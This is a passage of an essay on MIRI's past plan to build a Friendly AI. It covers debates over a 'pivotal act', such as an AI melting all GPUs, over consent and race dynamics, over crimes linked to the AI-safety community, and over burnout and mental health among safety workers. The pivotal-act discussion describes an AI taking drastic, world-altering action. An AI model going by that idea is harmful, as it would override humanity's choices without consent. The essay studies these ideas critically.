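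On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about their strategy. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". Karnofsky's 2012 review had described two uses for a theory of Friendliness, building the AI directly or giving the theory to others. Yudkowsky had little hope for the second. He didn't expect to go to a project 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and give its staff results that would make their AI safe. He said the work didn't have to happen in "MIRI's basement", but it had to happen in a project that had been far more worried about safety from the beginning than any existing one.

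He also discussed what the builders should do with a powerful AI that they didn't yet trust to act without human supervision. He said this raised "interesting moral challenges" and that they should use the AI's abilities to get out of that situation, not to "immediately go off and optimize the galaxy". This suggests that he had thought about the temptations of power, though he still assumed that a small group would have it.

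Hoffman thinks that people seek control when they stop believing that anyone else can be responsible for anything. Yudkowsky came close to that belief in the 2013 conversation, although he mostly doubted other people's competence. He thought governments could understand the dangers of biotechnology but not those of nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, and said it was not that hard to get powerful people to support caution about a technology with military implications. In MIRI's published summary (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei say it is relatively easy to rally people behind safety, and Yudkowsky answers, "No, it is hard." Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description of a problem would be enough to get academics working on it, whereas Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of it first.

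Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in 2026 that congressional offices had become far more receptive within about two weeks, after a widely read resignation post. Some offices then asked her group to help them understand possible legislation. So politicians could grasp the danger, as Karnofsky had expected, but many took it seriously only when AI was already very capable, roughly as Muehlhauser had feared.

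Between about 2014 and 2016, MIRI changed the kind of AI it hoped for. It had wanted what it later called a "sovereign", an AI that would act on its own understanding of what humanity wanted. It now wanted a limited AI that would carry out one task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and leave people to work out the rest. MIRI's researchers called this task a pivotal act. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Taylor recalls colleagues discussing whether an AI could melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI systems. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger.

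A limited AI leaves more power with the people who run it than a sovereign AI does, even though it sounds more modest. Once a sovereign AI is working, its builders can't misuse it, because it no longer takes orders. According to an article on task-directed AI that Taylor quoted, such a system "may tempt the users in ways that a Sovereign would not", for as long as they use it. A single act might not be enough. Dai pointed out that if an AI destroyed every GPU, companies would start making new ones the next day. Its operators would then have to act again or keep enough power to stop production.

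People who were there disagree about how far MIRI meant to do any of this itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembers MIRI's strategy as working on alignment, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He objected when Dai wrote that the plan was for a Friendly AI "to take over the world", and Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering". Habryka sees an enormous moral gap between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI on how to use it to end the danger. Dai guessed that people at MIRI had differing intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to help build the AI himself.

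The documents support Dai for the period up to 2013. They are less clear about later years, partly because MIRI kept most of its research confidential for four or five of those years. Hoffman predicts such secrecy, but MIRI also had a reason for it unrelated to wanting control, since its results might have helped someone else build a dangerous AI.

MIRI then abandoned the attempt. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, an earlier post by Dai, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that one purpose of a small team is to be able to stop if it can't show that a design is safe. Habryka thinks that MIRI did this when its confidential research failed. An organisation that mainly wanted power would have found stopping much harder, so MIRI's decision is good evidence against the simplest version of Hoffman's argument. But MIRI stopped because it didn't know how to make the AI safe, not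 because it doubted that a small group should build one.

### Dai's case against the plan

Dai thinks MIRI should have rejected the plan in 2013 even if alignment had turned out fairly easy. One of his objections is that the AI would have depended on Yudkowsky's metaethics, his theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Most professional philosophers might have disagreed with that theory, and nobody could have corrected it after launch.

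Dai's next objection concerns "illegible" problems, which Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, describes as crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed. Suppose a design has 20 hidden flaws, and a small team has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The team's chance of finding them all is about 36 per cent. If thousands of outside reviewers raised the chance for each flaw to 99.9 per cent, the chance of finding all 20 would be about 98 per cent. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have broken "provably secure" systems years after their designers published the proofs, because some assumption was wrong. MIRI was working on a harder and less familiar problem, and it planned to work quickly and in secret.

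Dai concludes that the plan was either pointless or reckless. A team that understood its own limits would never have been confident enough to launch the AI, and launching it anyway would have meant gambling with everyone's lives. Shulman's point about stopping fits the first case, since a team that stops is safe but has not built a Friendly AI. "Pointless" is a little too strong, though, because the team's research could still have been useful to others.

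Dai's other objections are closer to Hoffman's. At some point a small group would have held enough power to remake or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break moral rules that most people accept. Dai compares these rules to the Statement on Superintelligence, a recent public appeal against building superintelligence without strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. He also thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident, and that "we're lucky in a way" that his ideas for a safe AI never came close to working, because MIRI might well have destroyed the world if they had almost worked.

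Yudkowsky's own 2008 essays, including "Ethical Injunctions", had warned against such plans. He might answer that he wanted to give the power to a well-designed machine without human failings, but people would still have had to design the machine and decide that it was ready.

### Whether the plan started a race

Dai also blames the plan for the race between AI companies. He says the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join in, and made it hard for people who wanted to pause AI to attract attention or money. He cites an article according to which Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

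Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took the other side partly as devil's advocate, replied that Dai had mixed up Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to tell people how important and dangerous superhuman AI would be. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other. The talk and the introduction to Thiel had nothing to do with building anything at MIRI, and in 2000 Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger. Byrnes also doubted that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, had started the company to beat MIRI. He thought Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

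Byrnes accepts that the publicity probably brought powerful AI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment research. He leans towards warning people anyway, because they usually have a right to know when their lives are at risk. He also points out that Dai himself asked the institute in 2004 to do more to highlight the dangers.

Byrnes's distinction weakens the charge that trying to build a Friendly AI started the race. It is a weaker defence of Yudkowsky's overall influence, because his warnings and his plan both implied that the first group to build superhuman AI would shape the whole future. An ambitious founder could accept that and decide that he should be first. But this is a claim about what a few founders were thinking, and neither Dai nor Byrnes offers direct evidence for it.

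Dai has a similar difficulty with the idea that MIRI's optimism crowded out better plans. Around 2011, Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing that people should make humans more intelligent before building a superhuman AI. He reported that most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed, but the proposal then faded. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI contributed to this, but admits that he has no direct evidence. Yudkowsky had been fairly open to the proposal, and once wrote that he "may switch jobs" if enhancing humans proved easier and safer than Friendly AI, and powerful enough to matter.

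### Whether the alternatives were better

Byrnes's more general reply is that a list of faults can't show that a plan was wrong, because every alternative might have been worse. He agrees with most of Dai's list. But he expects someone to build superhuman AI eventually, and thinks any project that does will rely on untested ethics, overlook hidden problems, give a few people enormous power and ignore what most of the world wants. He thinks an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would have better procedures, but doubts that the result would be better than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010. If the laboratory waited for the world to agree, he argues, somebody else would build superhuman AI first.

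Dai preferred to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, who could work on the problem when they grew up. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so having more of them would speed up both and humanity would reach the same point sooner.

Whether a careful team should build the AI first depends heavily on how likely others are to build it soon. Suppose the team thinks its AI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, while a rival's would have a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that if nobody builds one for several decades, humanity will have a 90 per cent chance of learning to do it safely. Building first is then better only if the chance that a rival will otherwise build one is above 75 per cent. If the team has overrated itself and its true chance is 15 per cent, the threshold rises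 to about 94 per cent.

Byrnes finds the plan defensible because he thinks a rival is almost certain. In 2013, however, Yudkowsky was talking about a dangerous project 30 years away, so there may have been time to try something else first. Announcing an intention to win also makes rivals more likely. If Dai is even partly right about DeepMind and OpenAI, the plan helped create the conditions that seemed to justify it.

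AI companies now face the same question. Scott Alexander has criticised the view that anyone who takes the danger seriously must stop building AI at once, whatever others do. He thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, in which case humanity will need safety-minded people inside the companies. Zvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people need an extremely good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Alexander's argument resembles Byrnes's defence of MIRI, and is stronger in one respect because the rivals now exist. But every company in the race can use it, including those that overestimate how careful they are.

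### Whether anyone asked the rest of humanity

MIRI wanted a Friendly AI to serve humanity as a whole, which people who think MIRI wanted to rule the world have often overlooked. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, and should pay no special attention to its programmers' wishes. He said he wanted to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny or giving people a reason to fight over who wrote the AI's goals.

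*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay by Soares, describes a similar attitude among the researchers he knows. They often say that it shouldn't matter who does the job, as long as it is done properly, because any competent and decent group would reach the same result. They also say that none of them should end up as dictator for life.

Elmore is not satisfied by this. In her 2026 conversation with Shapira, she said that Yudkowsky had never asked himself whether it was acceptable "to just usurp the entire world by making the singularity". As she understands it, he wanted his team to build an AI and commit a pivotal act, which she calls a coup. Shapira replied that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* already took consent into account sufficiently, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to success. Elmore asked when he would have started. She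 wants a pause first, so that the public can debate and democratically decide what should happen next.

The 2004 proposal shows that Yudkowsky thought about what he owed the rest of humanity. But an AI that works out what people would want has not obtained their consent. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient if they think she would have agreed, because they can't ask her, but they may not operate on a conscious patient without her consent, even if they are sure she would agree once she understood her illness as well as they do. Humanity in 2004 was like the conscious patient. Nobody could have asked more than six billion people, but MIRI could have treated the lack of an answer as a reason not to go ahead.

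Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that if somebody is going to build the AI anyway, nobody will ask humanity, and an AI that tries to respect everyone's wishes is better than one that doesn't. One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* took this position, although he thought nobody should build AGI and had signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He could imagine telling a team to go ahead if its design had survived thorough checking and it had used a sane and moral process to work out how to govern the AI. Dai asked what that process would be and whether anyone had written it down. Dai thought real public support was incompatible with the speed and secrecy that the plan required.

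This seems to me the most serious problem with MIRI's plan, and it doesn't depend on anyone's desire for power.

### Three extreme cases

Critics sometimes cite crimes by people connected with effective altruism or AI safety as evidence that feeling responsible for the world can lead to wrongdoing.

In November 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, of fraud and conspiracy. A judge found that FTX's customers had lost $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His foundation had funded work on existential risk. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm and pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought utilitarian arguments for rules against lying and stealing didn't work. Her testimony suggests that his moral views made the fraud easier for him to accept. It doesn't show that he stole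 to prevent extinction, and the jury didn't have to decide why he wanted the money. Shortly after FTX collapsed, he agreed in messages to a Vox reporter that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. Wanting to save the world may have contributed to his crimes, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did.

The Zizians are a small group around a blogger called Ziz, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe and later turned against MIRI and CFAR. The Associated Press has linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of two of its associates. Prosecutors charged one associate with murdering a landlord in California in January 2025, allegedly to stop the landlord from testifying against other members, and another with murdering a Border Patrol agent in Vermont three days later. Neither charge depends on anyone's beliefs about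 AI. Ziz's interest in saving the world helps explain how the group formed, but it is only alleged to have caused the killings.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Shapira, a member of PauseAI, says in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* that the attacker had joined the group's online chat and written about 30 messages there. Summarising the messages from memory a few days after the attack, he said that one hinted at taking matters into one's own hands, and that other members made it clear they didn't do that. His account makes fear of AI a likely motive, but it doesn't show that the attacker felt personally responsible for saving the world, or that this feeling caused the attack.

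Some people blamed Yudkowsky for the attack. In 2023 he had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer who called the article violent rhetoric that had helped bring about the attack. Shapira answered that every strictly enforced treaty relies on force as a last resort, and that he and the movement's leaders oppose lawless violence. To establish the link, Alioto would need evidence that the attacker had read the article and taken a proposal for government action as permission to act alone.

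## What the motive does for people's work and health

Hardly anyone who wants to save the world turns to crime. The motive usually affects the people who have it more than anyone else. It can keep them at difficult work for decades, but some of them say it made them ill.

### Why people kept going

The field was tiny when Salamon joined it in 2008. By 2025, according to one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time for self-described AI safety organisations. The early workers could expect little money or recognition, so they must have had other reasons to stay.

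Worley stayed for 25 years. He says that he and everyone else spent the first decade trying to learn to think well enough to be useful on AI. From 2013 he lived in a shared rationalist house in Berkeley, among people who also cared about saving the world. He worked for a startup and spent nights and weekends on what he calls his "hobby" of figuring out how to save it. By 2020 he had noticed that philosophy interested him more than the engineering side of AI safety, so he started a philosophy book that he hoped would help other people do safety work. He finished it in 2026. He chose his subject because he wanted to save the world, but after 2020 his interests determined how he worked on it.

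Taylor's choice of job shows the motive's effect more clearly, because it cost her money. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls having offers from Google and MIRI when she finished her master's degree at Stanford. She chose MIRI, which paid less, partly because she thought its work was probably much more important. She also liked the people and their taste for abstract problems, and she found the research "very fun (at least for a time)". She did some of her best work there and met many of her current friends through MIRI and the community around it.

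A commenter called Ben gave a similar account under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay about fear among people who worry about AI. He says he has worked about as hard as he can since 2015, between 50 and 70 hours a week, with two to four weeks of holiday a year. He describes his work as "truth-seeking and world-saving infrastructure", but thinks he would work about as hard if he expected powerful AI five years sooner or 15 years later. He says he is doing what he wants to do and has never managed to work harder just by deciding to.

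This alarmed one reader, who had said the same things before burning out. The reader claimed that people can work very long hours for about 12 weeks, after which they get less done than in a normal week. Another reader, who had kept up such hours for much longer, asked for evidence. Someone else argued that burnout comes from effort that never seems to produce results, rather than from long hours. If that is right, AI safety is a risky field for devoted people, because hardly anyone in it can tell whether their work is helping.

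People with this motive also rule out other choices. A commenter on Taylor's account once suggested that a few unemployed computer scientists start a company together. One of them would agree only if the company worked on alignment, because he considered everything else irrelevant. A neglected field benefits from people like this, but he was turning down work while unemployed.

### Taylor's account and the replies

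Taylor's years at MIRI became much harder. She remembers noticing how other people were not up to solving the alignment problem, until she felt that "it was uniquely my job to solve the problem". MIRI also grew secretive, and researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on. When she wanted to publish an estimate of when AGI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that open discussion of the subject could bring it sooner. She began to worry that even her private thoughts might do enormous harm.

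In October 2017 she had a psychotic break. She had been taking psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once, which she later called overly ambitious. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world. After one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, she had months of severe depression. She writes that at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR also spent time in psychiatric institutions.

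Taylor does not regret choosing MIRI. She has no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her, and she believes that ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too.

Soares replied that he was sad she'd had a bad experience and thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan involving advanced nanotechnology. He said he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had offered the plan as his best concrete idea so far, without much confidence that it would work. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his reply.

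Former CFAR staff disagreed over a harsher account posted under a pseudonym in the same discussion. Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2018, responded point by point. He recognised the belief that CFAR was one of the only places doing anything worthwhile, and said he had argued against it at the time. He also confirmed that for a while staff had to attend group sessions where they were expected to be emotionally open. But he said the claim that employees became cut off from family and old friends did not match his experience, because his ties outside the community had grown stronger. He acknowledged that junior staff might have felt pressures that he did not. Another employee from those years said that several of the claims were false.

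People disagreed most sharply about what had caused Taylor's illness. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought she had left out the main cause. He wrote that most of the people who became psychotic around that time had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, and he blamed a combination of drugs and the idea that ordinary society is hopelessly corrupt. Vassar disputed this. After the two talked, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases in one part of the community, and that Vassar might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with some of the ideas that spread there, which Vassar denied.

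Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards*, published that December. She had used psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and considered him a minor influence on her. The friends who took her to hospital had been in touch with him when they decided to do so. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked a good deal with Vassar also said he was not the main cause. Taylor gave more weight to her work. She said that MIRI pressed her to see herself as powerful enough to do astronomical harm by default, and that her job included thinking seriously about futures in which an AI tortures vast numbers of people. She later imagined that she had created hell, which seemed to her a natural extension of those thoughts.

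People who become psychotic often build their delusions out of whatever they have been thinking about, so the resemblance between Taylor's delusions and her work does not show that the work caused her illness. She had also lost days of sleep, taken drugs and spent most of her social life among colleagues and their friends. Many people around her believed that the fate of the world depended on their research, and most did not become psychotic. Her account is better evidence of her earlier strain, when she felt she could not leave the problem to anyone else and was afraid to criticise the people she worked with.

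### Whether the fear is really about AI

A former CFAR instructor who writes as Valentine thinks many people are mistaken about the source of their fear. His 2022 essay "Here's the exit" describes someone with an old pain that she cannot bear to feel. She has learned to distract herself by thinking hard, and because she never looks at the pain directly, it seems to come from outside her. AI really might be dangerous, and the threat is large enough to explain how bad she feels. Thinking about AI distracts her from the pain but keeps her body in a state of alarm, which gives her another reason to keep thinking about it. Valentine compares this to drinking, which numbs a feeling without dealing with its cause.

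Without claiming that AI is safe, he suggests that readers check whether their hearts are pounding over a danger they can't affect in the next few minutes. If so, he thinks they are misperceiving their situation, even if they are right about the future. His remedy is to pause whenever the frightening thoughts return, pay attention to physical sensations for a few seconds, and then carry on. He says he was at his worst in 2015 and 2016, when even how CFAR handled rubbish at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive.

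Valentine also makes a much stronger claim, that people caught in this pattern cannot do useful work on AI until they have seen through it, and will probably make things worse if they try. Ngo objected in the main reply. He agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly, and said that paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance while reading the essay. But he thought people could do good work while they gradually came to terms with their feelings, and that nearly all the good work in history had probably been done that way. He thought this was more true of concrete research than of high-level strategy, where fear can more easily mislead people.

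Ngo also noticed that telling people to deal with their trauma before anything else resembles telling them to deal with AI before anything else. Valentine answered that he was talking about one particular source of pain, not every trauma, and that noticing the fear and stopping it from taking over could be enough.

Another reader tested the rule about pounding hearts with the example of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days. His door has a five-digit lock, and at one second per combination he needs almost 28 hours to try them all. The next few minutes won't decide whether he escapes, but he should still start now. Someone agreed that he should start, but replied that a racing heart would not help him try the combinations. On this reading, Valentine objects to panic but not to urgent action.

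The larger problem is that Valentine's explanation could be used to dismiss any worry, because a believer who disagrees can always be told that the pain is hiding itself. Two readers said their experience was nothing like his description, although they still expected AGI to wipe out humanity. Another recognised the pattern and said the advice would once have been tremendously good for them, but still thought AI might kill everyone. Valentine therefore seems to be right about some people, himself included, but he has given little reason to think that this kind of fear explains most people's belief in the danger.

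In his 2025 sequel, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine compares talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. If the situation in 2028 feels about as dire as it did in 2025, he wants people to consider that the mounting alarm may come from them and not from events. He also thinks that frightening people is a bad strategy for a slow danger. Alarming everyone makes sense when a house is burning, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, staying frightened will exhaust the people inside without helping them get out.

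The most common objection was that 2028 is too early. One commenter estimated that about 80 per cent of recorded forecasts would not yet have been proved wrong by then. Another pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be very weak evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. A third, who had eased off because of burnout, thought it made more sense to rest now and work hardest near the end. The test may never apply, since AI systems have improved so much since the essay appeared that 2028 is unlikely to feel like 2025.

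Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", gave a reply that bears more directly on Valentine's theory. Over the previous year, his forecasts had shifted later by about a year, which he said had been "really nice, psychologically". If his distress had come mainly from an old pain, changing his forecasts should have made little difference. This is only one person's remark, but one would expect it from someone who fears AI because he thinks it is dangerous.

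### Two decisions from 2026

Valentine had heard people say there was no point in saving for retirement. Soares has acted on a similar view. In an interview published in October 2026, he said he does not currently save for retirement and has not paid into his pension account for a decade. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50 per cent. He also said that extinction is not inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it.

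A 50 per cent chance of dying within ten years is a good reason to save less, but not to save nothing, because anyone who survives will still grow old. Someone who saved $10,000 a year for the past decade and earned 7 per cent a year would now have about $138,000. Soares may have had better uses for the money. Like Elon Musk, he might also expect savings to matter less if humanity survives, because AI will have made everyone rich. Savings are most useful if AI neither kills people nor makes them rich, so a person who stops saving is betting against that outcome.

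Soares's decision depends more on his forecast than on his motive. A taxi driver who shared the forecast but did nothing to change the outcome could stop saving money for the same reason. Worley gave up the motive but still held the belief. In November 2026, he explained that he was still recovering from his fourth concussion and had taken on a larger role at work. He also thought the most useful work had moved into policy and politics, which he had long avoided. And he had come to think that one person almost never saves the world. Many people working together stopped acid rain and protected the ozone layer.

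Because so many things changed at once, Worley's case cannot show whether giving up the mission is good for a person's health. The one person who had commented on his essay saw less reason to stop, reasoning that if nothing he does will matter, giving up won't matter either, so he may as well keep taking small steps in the right direction.

### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Psychologists have measured a difference similar to the one between Ben, who works long hours because he wants to, and the frightened people Valentine describes. Robert Vallerand and colleagues distinguish harmonious passion, in which people take up an activity freely and can fit it in with the rest of their lives, from obsessive passion, in which they feel driven to it by internal or external pressure and find it hard to stop. *Passion, Trait Self-Control, and Wellbeing* gives examples of the statements researchers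 ask people to rate. Someone with a harmonious passion for music might agree that it is "in harmony with other things that are part of me", while someone with an obsessive passion might agree that "my passion controls me".

According to *Perceived stress and harmonious passion*, a 2026 paper about entrepreneurs, people who are obsessive about an activity tend to rely on it for their self-esteem or use it to avoid their problems. Valentine's theory is about avoidance, while the commenter who had tried to start a company suspected that self-esteem was the weak point. If a person thinks she is good because she works on alignment, a persuasive critic who calls the work a scam can leave her feeling evil.

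The same paper summarises several studies of burnout. Among 161 physical education teachers in Spain, burnout was lower in those with more harmonious passion and higher in those with more obsessive passion. Researchers found the same link between obsessive passion and burnout among 81 special education teachers in Pakistan. But teachers who are already exhausted may start to feel that their work controls them, so these results do not show whether the obsessive passion or the burnout came first. Vallerand and colleagues (2010) partly addressed this problem by following 258 nurses in Quebec for six months. Obsessive passion predicted growing conflict between work and the rest of life, which predicted more burnout. Harmonious passion predicted less conflict and more satisfaction.

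None of these people thought humanity's survival depended on their work, so the findings may not apply to people who do. The findings also give only limited support to Valentine's comparison with drinking. *Perceived role isolation and work addiction risk among entrepreneurs* treats obsessive passion and addiction to work as related but separate conditions, and notes that the field needs to measure them more carefully.

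The two kinds of passion differ in how a person is attached to her work, not in how important she thinks it is. She could believe that nothing matters more than preventing extinction and still stop at six o'clock without feeling guilty, which is roughly what Soares tried to teach in "Replacing Guilt". But the priority view may make this harder. If dinner with friends is worthwhile only because it helps her work, she has to keep asking whether it helps enough.

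### What the surveys measured

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg, who studies psychology and decision-making, recently described a survey of people working on AI safety. The median respondent reported six psychological difficulties. Just over half said these had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
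|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. Fear of death ranked last among the complaints, which is surprising for people who work on extinction. Most of the common complaints would be familiar in any ambitious workplace. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the figures with surveys of young academics, including one in which 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Another commenter replied that academics suffer from low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. But many people in AI safety also move from one short contract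 to the next. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, about a fifth had also done another.

The people who answer such surveys may also be unrepresentative. If 30 per cent of a field's workers are burned out, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to fill in a questionnaire about burnout, 46 per cent of the answers will come from burned-out people. Nobody has a complete list of AI safety workers or effective altruists, so researchers cannot draw a random sample or calculate a meaningful response rate.

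This problem affects most of the surveys of effective altruists. In a 2018 survey, 45 per cent of the 303 respondents had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder at some point in their lives. In any country, at most about 25 per cent of people have such a disorder in a given year. A lifetime figure would be higher than a yearly one anyway, and people with a diagnosis may have been keener to respond. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* had 352 responses, but its organisers wanted to learn about people who were struggling rather than estimate how many there were. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* had fewer than 200 respondents, over a quarter of whom had, or thought they had, depression, an anxiety disorder or ADHD.

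The best evidence comes from the 2022 general survey of effective altruists, which was less likely to attract people with problems because it was not specifically about mental health. In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism reports that most respondents thought their involvement had improved their mental health or made no difference. The team suggests that having a purpose and like-minded friends is good for people, and that choosing one cause can be a relief because it gives them permission not to work on the others. Yudkowsky had described a similar relief in 2000.

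The team also points out that people who had a bad time may have left before they could take the survey, and that nobody knows how the respondents would have felt if they had never joined. One comparison partly avoids these problems because everyone in it stayed. Respondents who focused on the long-term future, which usually means existential risk, did not differ significantly from those who focused on present-day causes such as poverty. If worrying about extinction were especially harmful, the first group would probably have reported worse effects. But people can support a cause without making it the main motive of their lives, and people who work on present-day causes such as malaria can also lie awake feeling guilty.
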